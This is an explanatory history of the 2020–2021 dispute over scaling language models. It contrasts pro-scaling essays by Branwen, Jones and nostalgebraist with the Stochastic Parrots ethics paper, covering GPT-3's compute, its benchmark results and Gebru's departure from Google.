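# The scaling hypothesis and the case against ever-larger language models, 2020–2021: two rival bets and how they fared

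## What was a language model in 2020, and why did its size become a dispute?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become steadily more intelligent as their builders greatly increase the size of the network, the amount of training data and the computation used. The idea already existed, but it found a wider audience after May 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a program from the American company OpenAI that continues whatever text a user gives it. Several essayists took GPT-3 as strong evidence that making models larger would keep improving them. In the same year, a group of linguists and AI ethics researchers drafted a paper urging their field to look beyond ever-larger language models for better language technology.

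### Predicting the next token

A language model is a system that predicts text. The 2021 ethics paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, defines it as a system trained to estimate how likely a token is, given the text before or around it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in GPT-3 it covers about 0.7 of a word on average. Claude Shannon proposed such models in 1949, and engineers used them from the early 1980s as components in speech recognition and translation.

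The GPT models work strictly from left to right. Given "The cat sat on the", the network computes each token's probability of coming next, for all of the about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A program can produce a whole article by repeatedly picking one of the likelier tokens, adding it to the end of the text and running the network again.

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which start out random. During training, the software feeds the network a stretch of real text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Because the correct answer is always the next token in the text, nobody has to label anything, and builders can use a large part of the public web.

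Training reduces a model's loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it always gives it one quarter. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so it would be 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. On the Penn Treebank, an old test collection of English text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for the best earlier model under the same conditions.

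### What a training run costs in arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and a short rule gives it closely. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, so four more. The total of six comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and it yields the rule:

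training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3.15 × 10^23. Researchers often state such totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. Dividing gives roughly 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Brown and colleagues report 3,640 because they used the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. This estimate ignores the attention step, in which the network relates each token to earlier ones, but which usually accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

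This formula multiplies parameters by tokens, so the number of operations used to train GPT-3 would also have been enough to train a model a tenth of its size on ten times as much text. Finding out which of the two would predict text better takes an experiment.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had run such experiments by January 2020. They trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as each quantity grew. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. For model size, with ample data, theirs reads

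L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c a fitted constant. The exponent is small, so the gains are slow: doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 0.70. Whether the network was deep or wide barely mattered. Their advice to anyone with a growing budget was to spend most of it on a larger model and rather little on more text. The curves showed no sign of bending at the upper end, though the team noted that they must flatten somewhere before the loss reaches zero.

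### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues presented the model now known as GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained it on over 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it, which means they continued training it on labelled examples of a single task, adjusting its parameters to that task. The method beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 datasets, but every new task needed its own labelled data, often thousands of examples.

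GPT-2 followed in 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on millions of web pages and then tested it without fine-tuning (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the 127,000 training examples. It did poorly on other tests, answering only 4 percent of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

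GPT-3 had almost the same architecture as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters. The table compares the three GPT models with other models of the time. GPT-1's size comes from Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), and the GPT-2 figures come from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion of GPT-3 among researchers. Bender and colleagues compiled the remaining figures.

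| Model | Builder | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | 2018 | 117 million | 7,000 books |
| BERT | Google | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB |
| MegatronLM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| T-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| Switch-C | Google | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

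Switch-C, in the last row, is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, while GPT-3 uses all of its own. Comparing their totals therefore overstates how much computation Switch-C does for each prediction.

### What GPT-3 could newly do

GPT-3's main novelty was that users could give it a task by writing it down. A prompt might open with the line "Translate English to French", give three pairs such as "sea otter => loutre de mer", and end with "cheese =>". The most likely continuation is the French word for cheese. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning when the prompt holds several worked examples, typically 10 to 100, and zero-shot when it holds only an instruction. The model's parameters do not change, because the examples are only part of the text it continues.

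To see what size contributed, the team trained seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. Size made the most striking difference in arithmetic. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit problems only half the time and all harder ones less than 10 percent of the time. Memorisation can explain very little of GPT-3's success, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which look more like errors in calculation than in recall.

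GPT-3 scored 65 percent on analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, while the average applicant had scored 57 percent. The team also had about 80 people per model try to tell short machine-written news articles from real ones. They were right 86 percent of the time in the test of a deliberately bad model and 52 percent of the time in the test of GPT-3, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

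The paper reported uneven results. On SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, above a fine-tuned BERT at 69.0 but far below the best fine-tuned system at 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. A bug had also left some test material in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much. The team instead compared scores with and without the overlapping items and found negligible differences on most tests, which is reassuring but not conclusive.

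Even with those reservations, the comparison across eight model sizes made it hard to attribute the improvement to anything but scale. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports a discussion in which participants found it remarkable that such abilities came just from enlarging the model and its data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. Other researchers had already argued that increasing hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was the wrong way forward, citing a test called LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues replied that GPT-3 had raised the record on that test from 68 to 86 percent, and they judged that approach "still promising". In the same paper, they expected that text prediction alone would eventually reach its limits and need other methods as well,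 such as learning from human feedback.

### January 2020 to March 2021

The events on both sides fit into fourteen months.

- **January 2020:** Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. The first pro-scaling essays followed, among them *The Scaling Hypothesis* by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, who thought researchers had shown remarkably little interest in the result.
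- **October 2020:** Bender, Gebru and their co-authors submitted the ethics paper to a conference, as Sánchez García and Gasser, in *Stochastic Parrots*, recount.
- **2 December 2020:** Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, announced that Google had forced her out.
- **10 March 2021:** The authors presented the paper at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

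Gebru's departure turned a question for specialists into international news. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, reported that she left after Google had asked her to withdraw the paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives the two sides' differing accounts. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's bar for publication, partly because it left out recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased. He wrote that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it would not do. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her vacation, and Google cut off her email account before she returned. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest. Google had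 a commercial stake in the subject, since its search engine already used its language model BERT.

The ethics group consisted mostly of academics and corporate researchers. Emily Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Angelina McMillan-Major was a doctoral student there. By the time of the conference, Gebru and her former Google colleague Margaret Mitchell both said the company had fired them, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). Mitchell appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper lists four authors, but Bender credited seven people with the work in a talk that September, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021). The group addressed language technology researchers who were deciding what to build and what to spend on it, and was concerned about the harm large models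 might do and who would bear it.

The pro-scaling writers mostly published on personal websites and forums, for readers who wanted to know when machines might match human intelligence. They relied on OpenAI's measurements and did not run the experiments themselves. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen complained that professional AI researchers had no coherent account of how progress happens and so could not forecast it.

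The two groups sometimes meant different things by size. Branwen wrote of enlarging networks, data and compute together, while Bender and colleagues measured size by parameters and training data. Much of their criticism concerned the data, including the objection that text was being collected faster than anyone could document it. That objection could hold even if larger networks kept improving.

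## What did the pro-scaling essays claim?

Gwern Branwen had expected the gains from size to fade at about the scale of GPT-3. Branwen thought the models that companies built after GPT-2 looked like the start of a bend in the scaling curves, and that past 100 billion parameters a larger model might no longer be worth its cost. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its performance matched the earlier curves. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen tries to explain why and to work out what would follow if the curves continued.

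### The blessings of scale

Branwen wrote that problems in deep learning often become easier at larger scale, whereas in most research small versions of a problem are manageable and large ones are hopeless. In Branwen's account, a bigger network with more data and harder tasks learns faster, trains more stably and handles new cases better, and faults that seemed to need a cleverer design go away. Branwen called these effects the "blessings of scale".

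Many of the examples come from outside language. In CoinRun and Procgen, video games whose levels are generated by a program, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to manage levels they had never seen. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt looked like the same effect, since nobody had designed the network for it. Branwen quotes Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Google's AI lab DeepMind, as saying "You can't stop it" about a similar effect in his own experiments, where networks with memory learned how to learn whatever their architecture.

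Branwen's explanation is tentative and draws on several debated lines of research. A big network can represent a vast number of different solutions to the same task. Early in training it tends to learn shortcuts, such as memorising, because they are quick to learn. For example, a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of adding would take up, so on a small dataset memorising the sums takes less space. The internet holds far more sums than that. As the number of sums grows, addition itself eventually becomes the simplest way to predict them all, and the network may switch to it quite suddenly. Learning from examples in the prompt could arise the same way, once the text contains so many slightly different tasks that one general method takes less space than learning each of them. On this account, GPT-2 was too small or had trained too briefly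 to learn such a method.

This fits the arithmetic results, where the 13-billion-parameter model failed at sums that GPT-3 could do. But Branwen ran no experiment to test it. And if abilities appear suddenly, it is hard to predict which ones will appear.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Branwen distinguished two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The strong version holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, such as the transformer behind the GPT models, they can simply train larger and larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The weak version holds that human-level AI still needs the right algorithms for memory, exploration, planning and so on. Each will need a lot of computing power, but researchers will have to find them one at a time because larger networks alone won't produce them.

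Branwen attributed the weak version to DeepMind, which took much of its inspiration from neuroscience, and the strong one to OpenAI. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, and would probably have fallen behind if it had competed using DeepMind's approach. It therefore had little to lose by betting on scale, even if the bet was wrong. The strong version is the one that justifies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a bigger copy of the same program.

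Branwen came to accept the strong version of the scaling hypothesis after years of scepticism, having thought in 2004 that its advocates' arguments sounded like numerology. The essay calls GPT "a big part" of the picture and imagines successors that would train on images and video as well as text and work inside a planning system.

### Why the last fraction of error should matter most

To explain why predicting text should produce anything like intelligence, Branwen described a network's progress through training. Branwen's figures are in bits per character, which means they use base-2 logarithms and are averaged over characters rather than tokens. They come from experience with small networks that read text one character at a time, and Branwen offered them only as an illustration.

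An untrained network needs 8 bits to predict each character. Once it has learned that *e* is more common than *z* and that a space appears about every five letters, it needs about 5. Learning which words exist lowers this to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. Between 1 and 2 bits, its text can pass as human for a few sentences before it contradicts itself, for example by having a dead character speak. People need about 0.7 bits for the same task.

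The later improvements are small because the mistakes they correct are rare. Branwen's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A network that has no idea whether "he" or "she" comes next loses one bit there, and the sentence has about seventy characters, so always getting the pronoun right improves the average by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering over ten sentences that a character is dead improves it by less than a ten-thousandth. Yet these mistakes separate a program that babbles from one that follows a story. Branwen argued that after the easy patterns, a model still has to learn logic, causation, common sense and people's motives, and that to predict every text as well as a person could, it would have to understand what the person understands.

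The essay compares this with human lives. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or climb stairs, and people differ mostly in rare decisions, where one bad choice out of millions can send someone to jail. A tiny average improvement matters a great deal if it improves those decisions.

Branwen admitted to never having found this argument convincing before GPT-3, saying it felt "too much like a magic trick". Computer science has plenty of methods that would solve everything in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe, and prediction might have been another. Learning the subtle patterns might have required more text than exists. The networks might have been far too small, or might have had the wrong design for abstract thought. Or they might have kept absorbing facts forever, since facts also reduce the error, without learning to reason.

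Branwen's empirical answer to all this is that "apparently, it would've worked fine." That is a fair answer to the worry that nothing useful would happen at an affordable scale, but it doesn't settle how much reasoning each further reduction in error would bring. Branwen acknowledged this in the essay's question-and-answer passage, replying "I don't know" when asked what larger models would learn, and knew of nobody who did.

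### The compute law, worked through

Branwen was far more definite about the loss itself. Brown and colleagues had fitted a formula that predicts it from training compute alone:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of 1.73. With 1,000 times the compute, C is 3.64 million, the power comes to 0.484 and the loss to 1.24. Every tenfold increase in compute takes off about a tenth of the loss.

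The table extends this further, ending with Branwen's guess at human level. Its costs are multiples of the estimated $5 million for GPT-3, with no allowance for cheaper hardware or better methods.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Petaflop/s-days | Predicted loss | Perplexity | Cost at GPT-3's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,640 | 1.73 | 5.7 | $5 million |
| 10 | 36,400 | 1.55 | 4.7 | $50 million |
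| 100 | 364,000 | 1.39 | 4.0 | $500 million |
| 1,000 | 3.64 million | 1.24 | 3.5 | $5 billion |
| 2.2 million | 8 billion | 0.86 | 2.4 | $11 trillion |

Branwen wrote in the essay that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the two numbers seem to be in different units. Branwen calculated the first by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity on web text, which was about 10. This gives the loss in bits: log2(10) = 3.32. The 1.73 appears to be in nats, which use the natural logarithm. In nats, GPT-2's loss is ln(10) = 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is about a quarter.

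The Penn Treebank scores support that reading. Perplexity there fell from about 36 to 20.5, a drop of 0.56 nats, almost exactly the gap between 2.30 and 1.73. If 1.73 were in bits, the drop on web text would be about twice as large. Even the corrected figure is rough, because OpenAI measured the two models on different collections of text.

The correction barely weakens the argument and may even strengthen it. Branwen asked what cutting the loss by another 30 percent might bring, if halving it had brought so much. In fact, GPT-3's new abilities came from a drop of about 25 percent, and the formula predicted that 1,000 times the compute would cut the loss by another 28 percent, about as much as the last step.

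The estimate of human level is much shakier. Hardly any test had scores for both people and GPT-3, so Branwen guessed from scraps of evidence that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's. Putting the resulting human-level figure, 0.86, into the formula gives 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Because the exponent is so small, a different guess changes the answer enormously. If people were only a quarter better than GPT-3, the formula would give about 400 times. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible. If the largest training runs kept doubling their compute every 3.4 months, they would reach the 2.2 million figure in 2027, which Branwen took as a good reason to doubt that the doubling would last. If developers instead waited for prices to fall, the cost would drop to about a billion dollars by 2038.

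### What the essay forecast

Some of Branwen's predictions were specific enough to check later.

- Models with trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful, at budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million.
- Many tests would fall by 10 trillion parameters. The example was WinoGrande, where a model has to use common sense to decide which of two things a sentence refers to.
- The cost of a given level of performance would halve about every 16 months, so that a second GPT-3 would cost $2.5 million by mid-2021.
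- Few organisations would change course, let alone start an arms race. Google and DeepMind had the hardware, the money and the people, but in Branwen's view they lacked the conviction.

Branwen added in an October 2020 note that, after 152 days, nobody else had built a model even larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter T-NLG. The count left out mixture-of-experts models, because Branwen considered that their parameters took little compute and were mostly inactive. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen (2022) judged that the scaling curves had still not bent.

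These forecasts are mostly about size, money and behaviour. Branwen scolded AI researchers for refusing to say what models of one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do, but made few such predictions in the essay apart from those about WinoGrande and similar tests.

Branwen thought it absurd that many researchers objected to the cost, since making GPT-3 a hundred times larger would cost at most a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. Branwen also argued that the expense would be temporary, because it is easier to make something efficient "after it exists than before". For example, OpenAI had trained its Dota 2 program over many months while changing its design. When the company used what it had learned to train a new version from scratch, that version needed a fifth of the training and beat the old one 98 percent of the time. Developers could also use a large model to train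 a far smaller one, sometimes a hundredth of the size. Branwen dismissed "green AI", the search for small models without building large ones first, as increasingly futile.

### Andy Jones and the missing billion dollars

Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, worried that if money was the only obstacle, somebody might remove it quickly. He wrote *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) in the summer after GPT-3 appeared. Jones used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could build a transformative AI but have not realised it. When someone finally realises this and builds one, it is much more capable than anyone expected. Jones thought GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

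The argument is that large technology companies could easily afford to spend a billion dollars on a model 100 times larger than GPT-3. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from market.

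The price could also fall. The $5 million figure was based on $10,000 processors, or about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. Jones calculated that the cheapest suitable chips would cut this to about $25, though other bottlenecks would surely keep anyone from reaching that price.

Jones then considered other obstacles. Several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust Nvidia's supply of processors. Connecting half a million processors might also be a serious problem. Jones admitted to knowing too little about distributed training to judge, but thought engineers could probably design algorithms around it. A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, which Jones thought somebody could gather from books and the web. Running it would cost about $2 a page, still cheap compared with a human writer.

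The most serious problem for the pro-scaling essays came from the scaling research itself. Kaplan and colleagues had expected their curves to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. Jones suspected a misunderstanding and did not pursue the point. A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* did, crediting the blogger nostalgebraist with the argument that GPT-3 was already close to the limit and that data, not computing power, would run short. Branwen's figure of 1.24 also lies beyond this limit, by a factor of more than 300. Neither writer discussed in any detail how best to divide compute between model size and text.

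Branwen agreed with Jones about the money but replied that Google and DeepMind had no such project because they did not believe in scaling the way OpenAI's leaders did. Another reader worried that Branwen's reply amounted to a persuasive essay for competing with OpenAI, and was told that technology executives could work that out for themselves. Nine months later, Jones called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not having made firmer predictions.

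### Reading the benchmark curves

A steady fall in loss does not guarantee a steady improvement in anything people care about. *Predictions for GPT-N*, another forum post from 2020, examined how the two were related in GPT-3's published results. It covered 63 tests, each with scores for eight model sizes, and judged the shape of the curves mostly by eye.

About half of the curves seemed to be levelling off, including those for LAMBADA, several reading-comprehension tests and a test of everyday physics. Others, such as trivia questions and the SuperGLUE average, rose in a straight line, and a few, such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, rose faster. A second reader found some curves ambiguous, including the WinoGrande curve on which Branwen's forecast for that test relied. The author doubted that a larger GPT would become a general-purpose question-answering system, and warned that eight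 data points spanning a roughly thousandfold range in size were a weak basis for extrapolating much further.

Commenters found the method flawed because a score that cannot exceed 100 percent must eventually flatten. GPT-3 was already close to the maximum or to human scores on LAMBADA and two of the other tests where its scores were levelling off. One commenter, who used GPT-3 to study Indonesian, thought the translation scores missed what mattered. They measure how closely the output matches a reference sentence and give no credit for explaining a cultural reference or choosing the right level of politeness, both of which the commenter had seen GPT-3 do.

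### The dissent of nostalgebraist

The sharpest criticism came from the blogger nostalgebraist, who liked these models a great deal, had written at length about GPT-2 and had built a chatbot on it. Days after the GPT-3 paper came out, nostalgebraist (2020) published a response titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*.

He argued that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. In his view, GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what large transformers could do before people knew. By 2020 everybody knew, and three companies had already built models larger than GPT-2. He was also unimpressed by GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. In one of the paper's graphs, giving the model one worked example improved its results, but further examples added almost nothing.

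GPT-3's arithmetic puzzled him most. OpenAI's team had put 50 solved sums into the prompt before asking for a new one, but a model that had learned to add from its training text should not need 50 examples, and the fiftieth could add hardly anything to the first 49. The alternative was that GPT-3 could work out an unfamiliar formal system from examples alone. That would be a kind of general intelligence, which he doubted it had. He later proposed inventing false arithmetics, in which the symbols mean something else, to test whether the model does about as well on those.

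His favorite result was one the paper barely mentioned. Given the definition that doing a "farduddle" means jumping up and down very fast, GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence about an excited little sister doing "crazy farduddles". The team tried six such words, and GPT-3 succeeded with all of them.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the result was newsworthy because it confirmed the GPT-2 paper's prediction that scaling up would bring more impressive and more general abilities. One reader, who had half expected some hidden obstacle, went from 60 to 90 percent confident that language models would scale. Another reply compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the stereotypical hostile referee of a scientific paper.

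A commenter called dxu made the most substantial objection, arguing that size had not yet started to help on the tasks where nostalgebraist thought it had stopped helping. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, hardly moved between 2.6 and 13 billion parameters and then jumped at 175 billion. Arithmetic scores were mostly flat up to 6.7 billion and then rose sharply. Scores on other tasks that looked flat might also jump in larger models. When nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again, he saw only noise, except in arithmetic. Neither of them could prove their interpretation with eight models and no error bars.

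The exchange showed that he would have predicted that language modelling would keep improving smoothly and that models fine-tuned for a task would keep a large lead over models given only a prompt. He wrote that, in practice, spending a few days preparing labelled examples gave better results than anything he could get without them.

By late 2021 he had taken some of this back. He wrote that it was "just wrong" to have called the GPT-3 paper about the least interesting one imaginable, since it was worth knowing what happened at that scale even if the answer was nothing new. He had also been too sure that large transformers were basically like small ones, and had wrongly thought this was the general view. He had not realized that OpenAI meant people to use the model through prompts, and was "blindsided" when the company began offering it that way. He stood by most of his criticism of the experiments.

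### Smarter, or only more reliable?

His fuller case came in November 2021 with *larger language models may disappoint you*, a draft he had written in July and despaired of finishing. It sets out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It may fall all the way to the randomness inherent in text.
3. A model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities.
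4. The models become smarter quickly enough, along the way, for this to matter.

He accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. The argument is urgent if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, but irrelevant if it takes 10^100 times as much. The abilities people care about might all appear only in the last sliver of loss, far below any level a developer could afford to reach. Branwen's own idea then counts against the forecast, because the deeper the last bits are, the longer they may take to reach.

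Enthusiasts believed the fourth step because GPT-3 seemed so much smarter than GPT-2. According to nostalgebraist, nobody had properly measured whether GPT-3 was smarter. A mouse in a maze with food at the end has a reason to show what it can do. A language model has only learned to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes. A poor answer may mean that the model lacks the ability or that it misinterpreted the prompt. Prompting therefore underestimates what any one model can do. It also exaggerates the benefit of size, because larger models are better at inferring what the questioner wants.

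He preferred to train a model further on the task itself, which he called ecological evaluation. By that standard GPT-3 compared badly with BERT, because on most tests GPT-3 with a prompt did only about as well as a fine-tuned BERT one five-hundredth its size. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its results with prompts showed, or its extra parameters had added very little.

As evidence, he cited experiments by a blogger called janus on why GPT-3 translated French better after seeing examples. Without examples, it often didn't attempt a translation and returned a blank line or more French. The examples mainly made the task clear. OpenAI researchers had also reported that models with 100 million parameters answer "George Washington" whichever president they are asked about, and that models need about 3 billion to get the order of the presidents right. In a small test of his own, he gave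 the GPT-2 models a plain list of presidents with their dates and looked at their top ten guesses for each next name. The small models' guesses often included the right one.

He concluded that scale makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. Training rewards a model for fixing its worst weaknesses first, so it becomes passable at everything early and then improves everywhere at once. Larger models go longer without a blunder, but their blunders are just as senseless. In one GPT-3 sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing, and the text ends as a cheerful review. He thought people could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones because most samples were bland enough to pass, though one was occasionally absurd. He expected future larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal", automating routine work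 with language without being smart in any way that GPT-2 was not.

Before publishing, he added corrections to his own claims. A method from March 2021 had already made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, so he was wrong to say that nobody knew how to measure them. He had also thought that only arithmetic improved abruptly with scale, but in early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tests, performance on two of the four example tasks did so at around 100 billion parameters.

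In the discussion under *larger language models may disappoint you*, janus, who sided with the enthusiasts, explained how smooth progress could produce sudden jumps. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent it finishes more than a third of the time, and at 99.9 percent about nine times in ten. An improvement of about ten percentage points on single steps therefore takes the model from almost never finishing the task to usually finishing it.

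nostalgebraist had not thought of this and granted that it might explain the arithmetic. He pointed out that writing a paragraph also takes many steps and yet improves gradually, perhaps because an odd word seldom ruins the whole. The jump appears only where a model's accuracy happens to be passing through the right range.

They also disagreed about reasoning. janus supported part of the complaint about prompts. In janus's tests, GPT-3 sorted a list of five numbers correctly 28 percent of the time after a plain request and 76 percent when the prompt looked like Python documentation. But GPT-3 evidently had the ability, and janus saw no reason why larger models should not learn real patterns of thought in addition to their surface features. nostalgebraist suspected that the model was averaging over many imperfectly memorized programming tutorials. He wrote that his own thinking felt like a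 babbler that produces arguments and a critic that throws most of them away, whereas GPT has to build on every word it has already written. He expected a language model to do better as one component of a larger system, with something else acting as the critic.

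## What did the ethics argument claim, and where did it conflict with the essays?

Bender and colleagues agreed with the pro-scaling writers that larger language models were getting better results. They pointed out that even an older kind of model, which only counts how often short runs of words occur, had steadily improved at translating Arabic as its builders gave it more text. Adding parameters brought no noticeable gain in later recurrent networks, but transformers had kept improving with both more parameters and more data. Bender and colleagues expected models to keep growing as long as larger ones performed better. They doubted that the benefits of this growth outweighed its drawbacks, or that it was bringing the field closer to its long-term goals.

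The paper is a survey with no experiments. Bender described its origins in a 2021 podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*. Gebru had noticed the push towards bigger models and asked Bender whether she knew of any papers on the possible downsides. Bender knew of none, but she replied with five or six things to worry about, and a day later she realised that her list was practically an outline. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues wrote the paper in about a month, without all of them ever speaking together. The paper therefore gathers very different kinds of objections, only some of which concern size. Much of it deals with the biased and abusive language that models pick up from the web.

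### Costs first

The group asked researchers to consider a model's environmental impact and financial cost before deciding to build it. At the scale of GPT-3 and its rivals, they wrote, researchers should consider the environmental impact first. They relied on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and her collaborators on the emissions and price of training language models. The study estimated that raising an English-to-German translation score by 0.1 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version, added about $150,000 in computing costs.

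That is a terrible return, but the money paid for neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs to find a better one. The figure is weak evidence of the return on enlarging a single design, which is what Branwen's curve describes.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made a better case about who was harmed and who benefited. It asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to bear the environmental harm from ever-larger English models. Nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The benefits went mostly to people who could afford a smart speaker and spoke a language variety it could handle.

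High costs also limit who can do research. In an interview with Tech Brew, *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), Bender said that when a whole field adopts one expensive method, it excludes anyone who lacks the computing power or works on a language with too little text. Both this point and the one about fairness can hold even if larger models succeed. If anything, being unable to build the largest models matters more when those models work well.

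The compute used for the largest deep learning models had grown 300,000-fold in six years, far faster than computer chips had improved. The group supported a call by Schwartz and co-authors to judge research by its efficiency as well as its accuracy, an approach they called "green AI". Schwartz's team had sampled papers from three big conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that most claimed better accuracy as their only main contribution. Schwartz's proposal is milder than the kind of green AI that Branwen had dismissed, since a large model could still be judged favorably if its results justified the energy it used.

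The paper also contains a concession that fits Branwen's view of costs quite well. Once a company puts a model into a product, running it may eventually cost much more than training it did. In that case, the group wrote, a model that is cheap to run may be the better choice even if it was expensive to train.

### What a high score measures

The case for larger models relied heavily on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. BERT had set records on several benchmarks designed to test language understanding or common sense. Bender and her co-authors thought these records showed much less than they seemed to, because other researchers had carefully removed accidental cues from the test questions and found that the models had been relying on those cues. Bender's group also argued, on theoretical grounds, that a system trained only on the form of language has no access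 to its meaning.

A model could therefore keep scoring higher without coming closer to understanding language. Researchers would then write harder tests, larger models would do well on those too, and nobody would have learned how to build a system that understands. The group asked whether the field had been "led down the garden path".

In the Gradient Dissent interview, Bender said benchmarks had improved her field, where people used to only describe a system and show a few sample outputs. But she objected to what people concluded from the scores. Her example was a Microsoft publicity piece claiming that computers now understood English better than people, because one system had beaten some humans on a benchmark called GLUE.

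She also explained that an average score can hide serious errors. Systems that use language models often handle negation badly. If a speech recogniser gets one word in twenty wrong, writing "a" instead of "the" hardly matters, but dropping a "not" reverses the meaning. She recommended adding tests for particular kinds of sentence, auditing how results differ between groups of people, and examining the errors closely.

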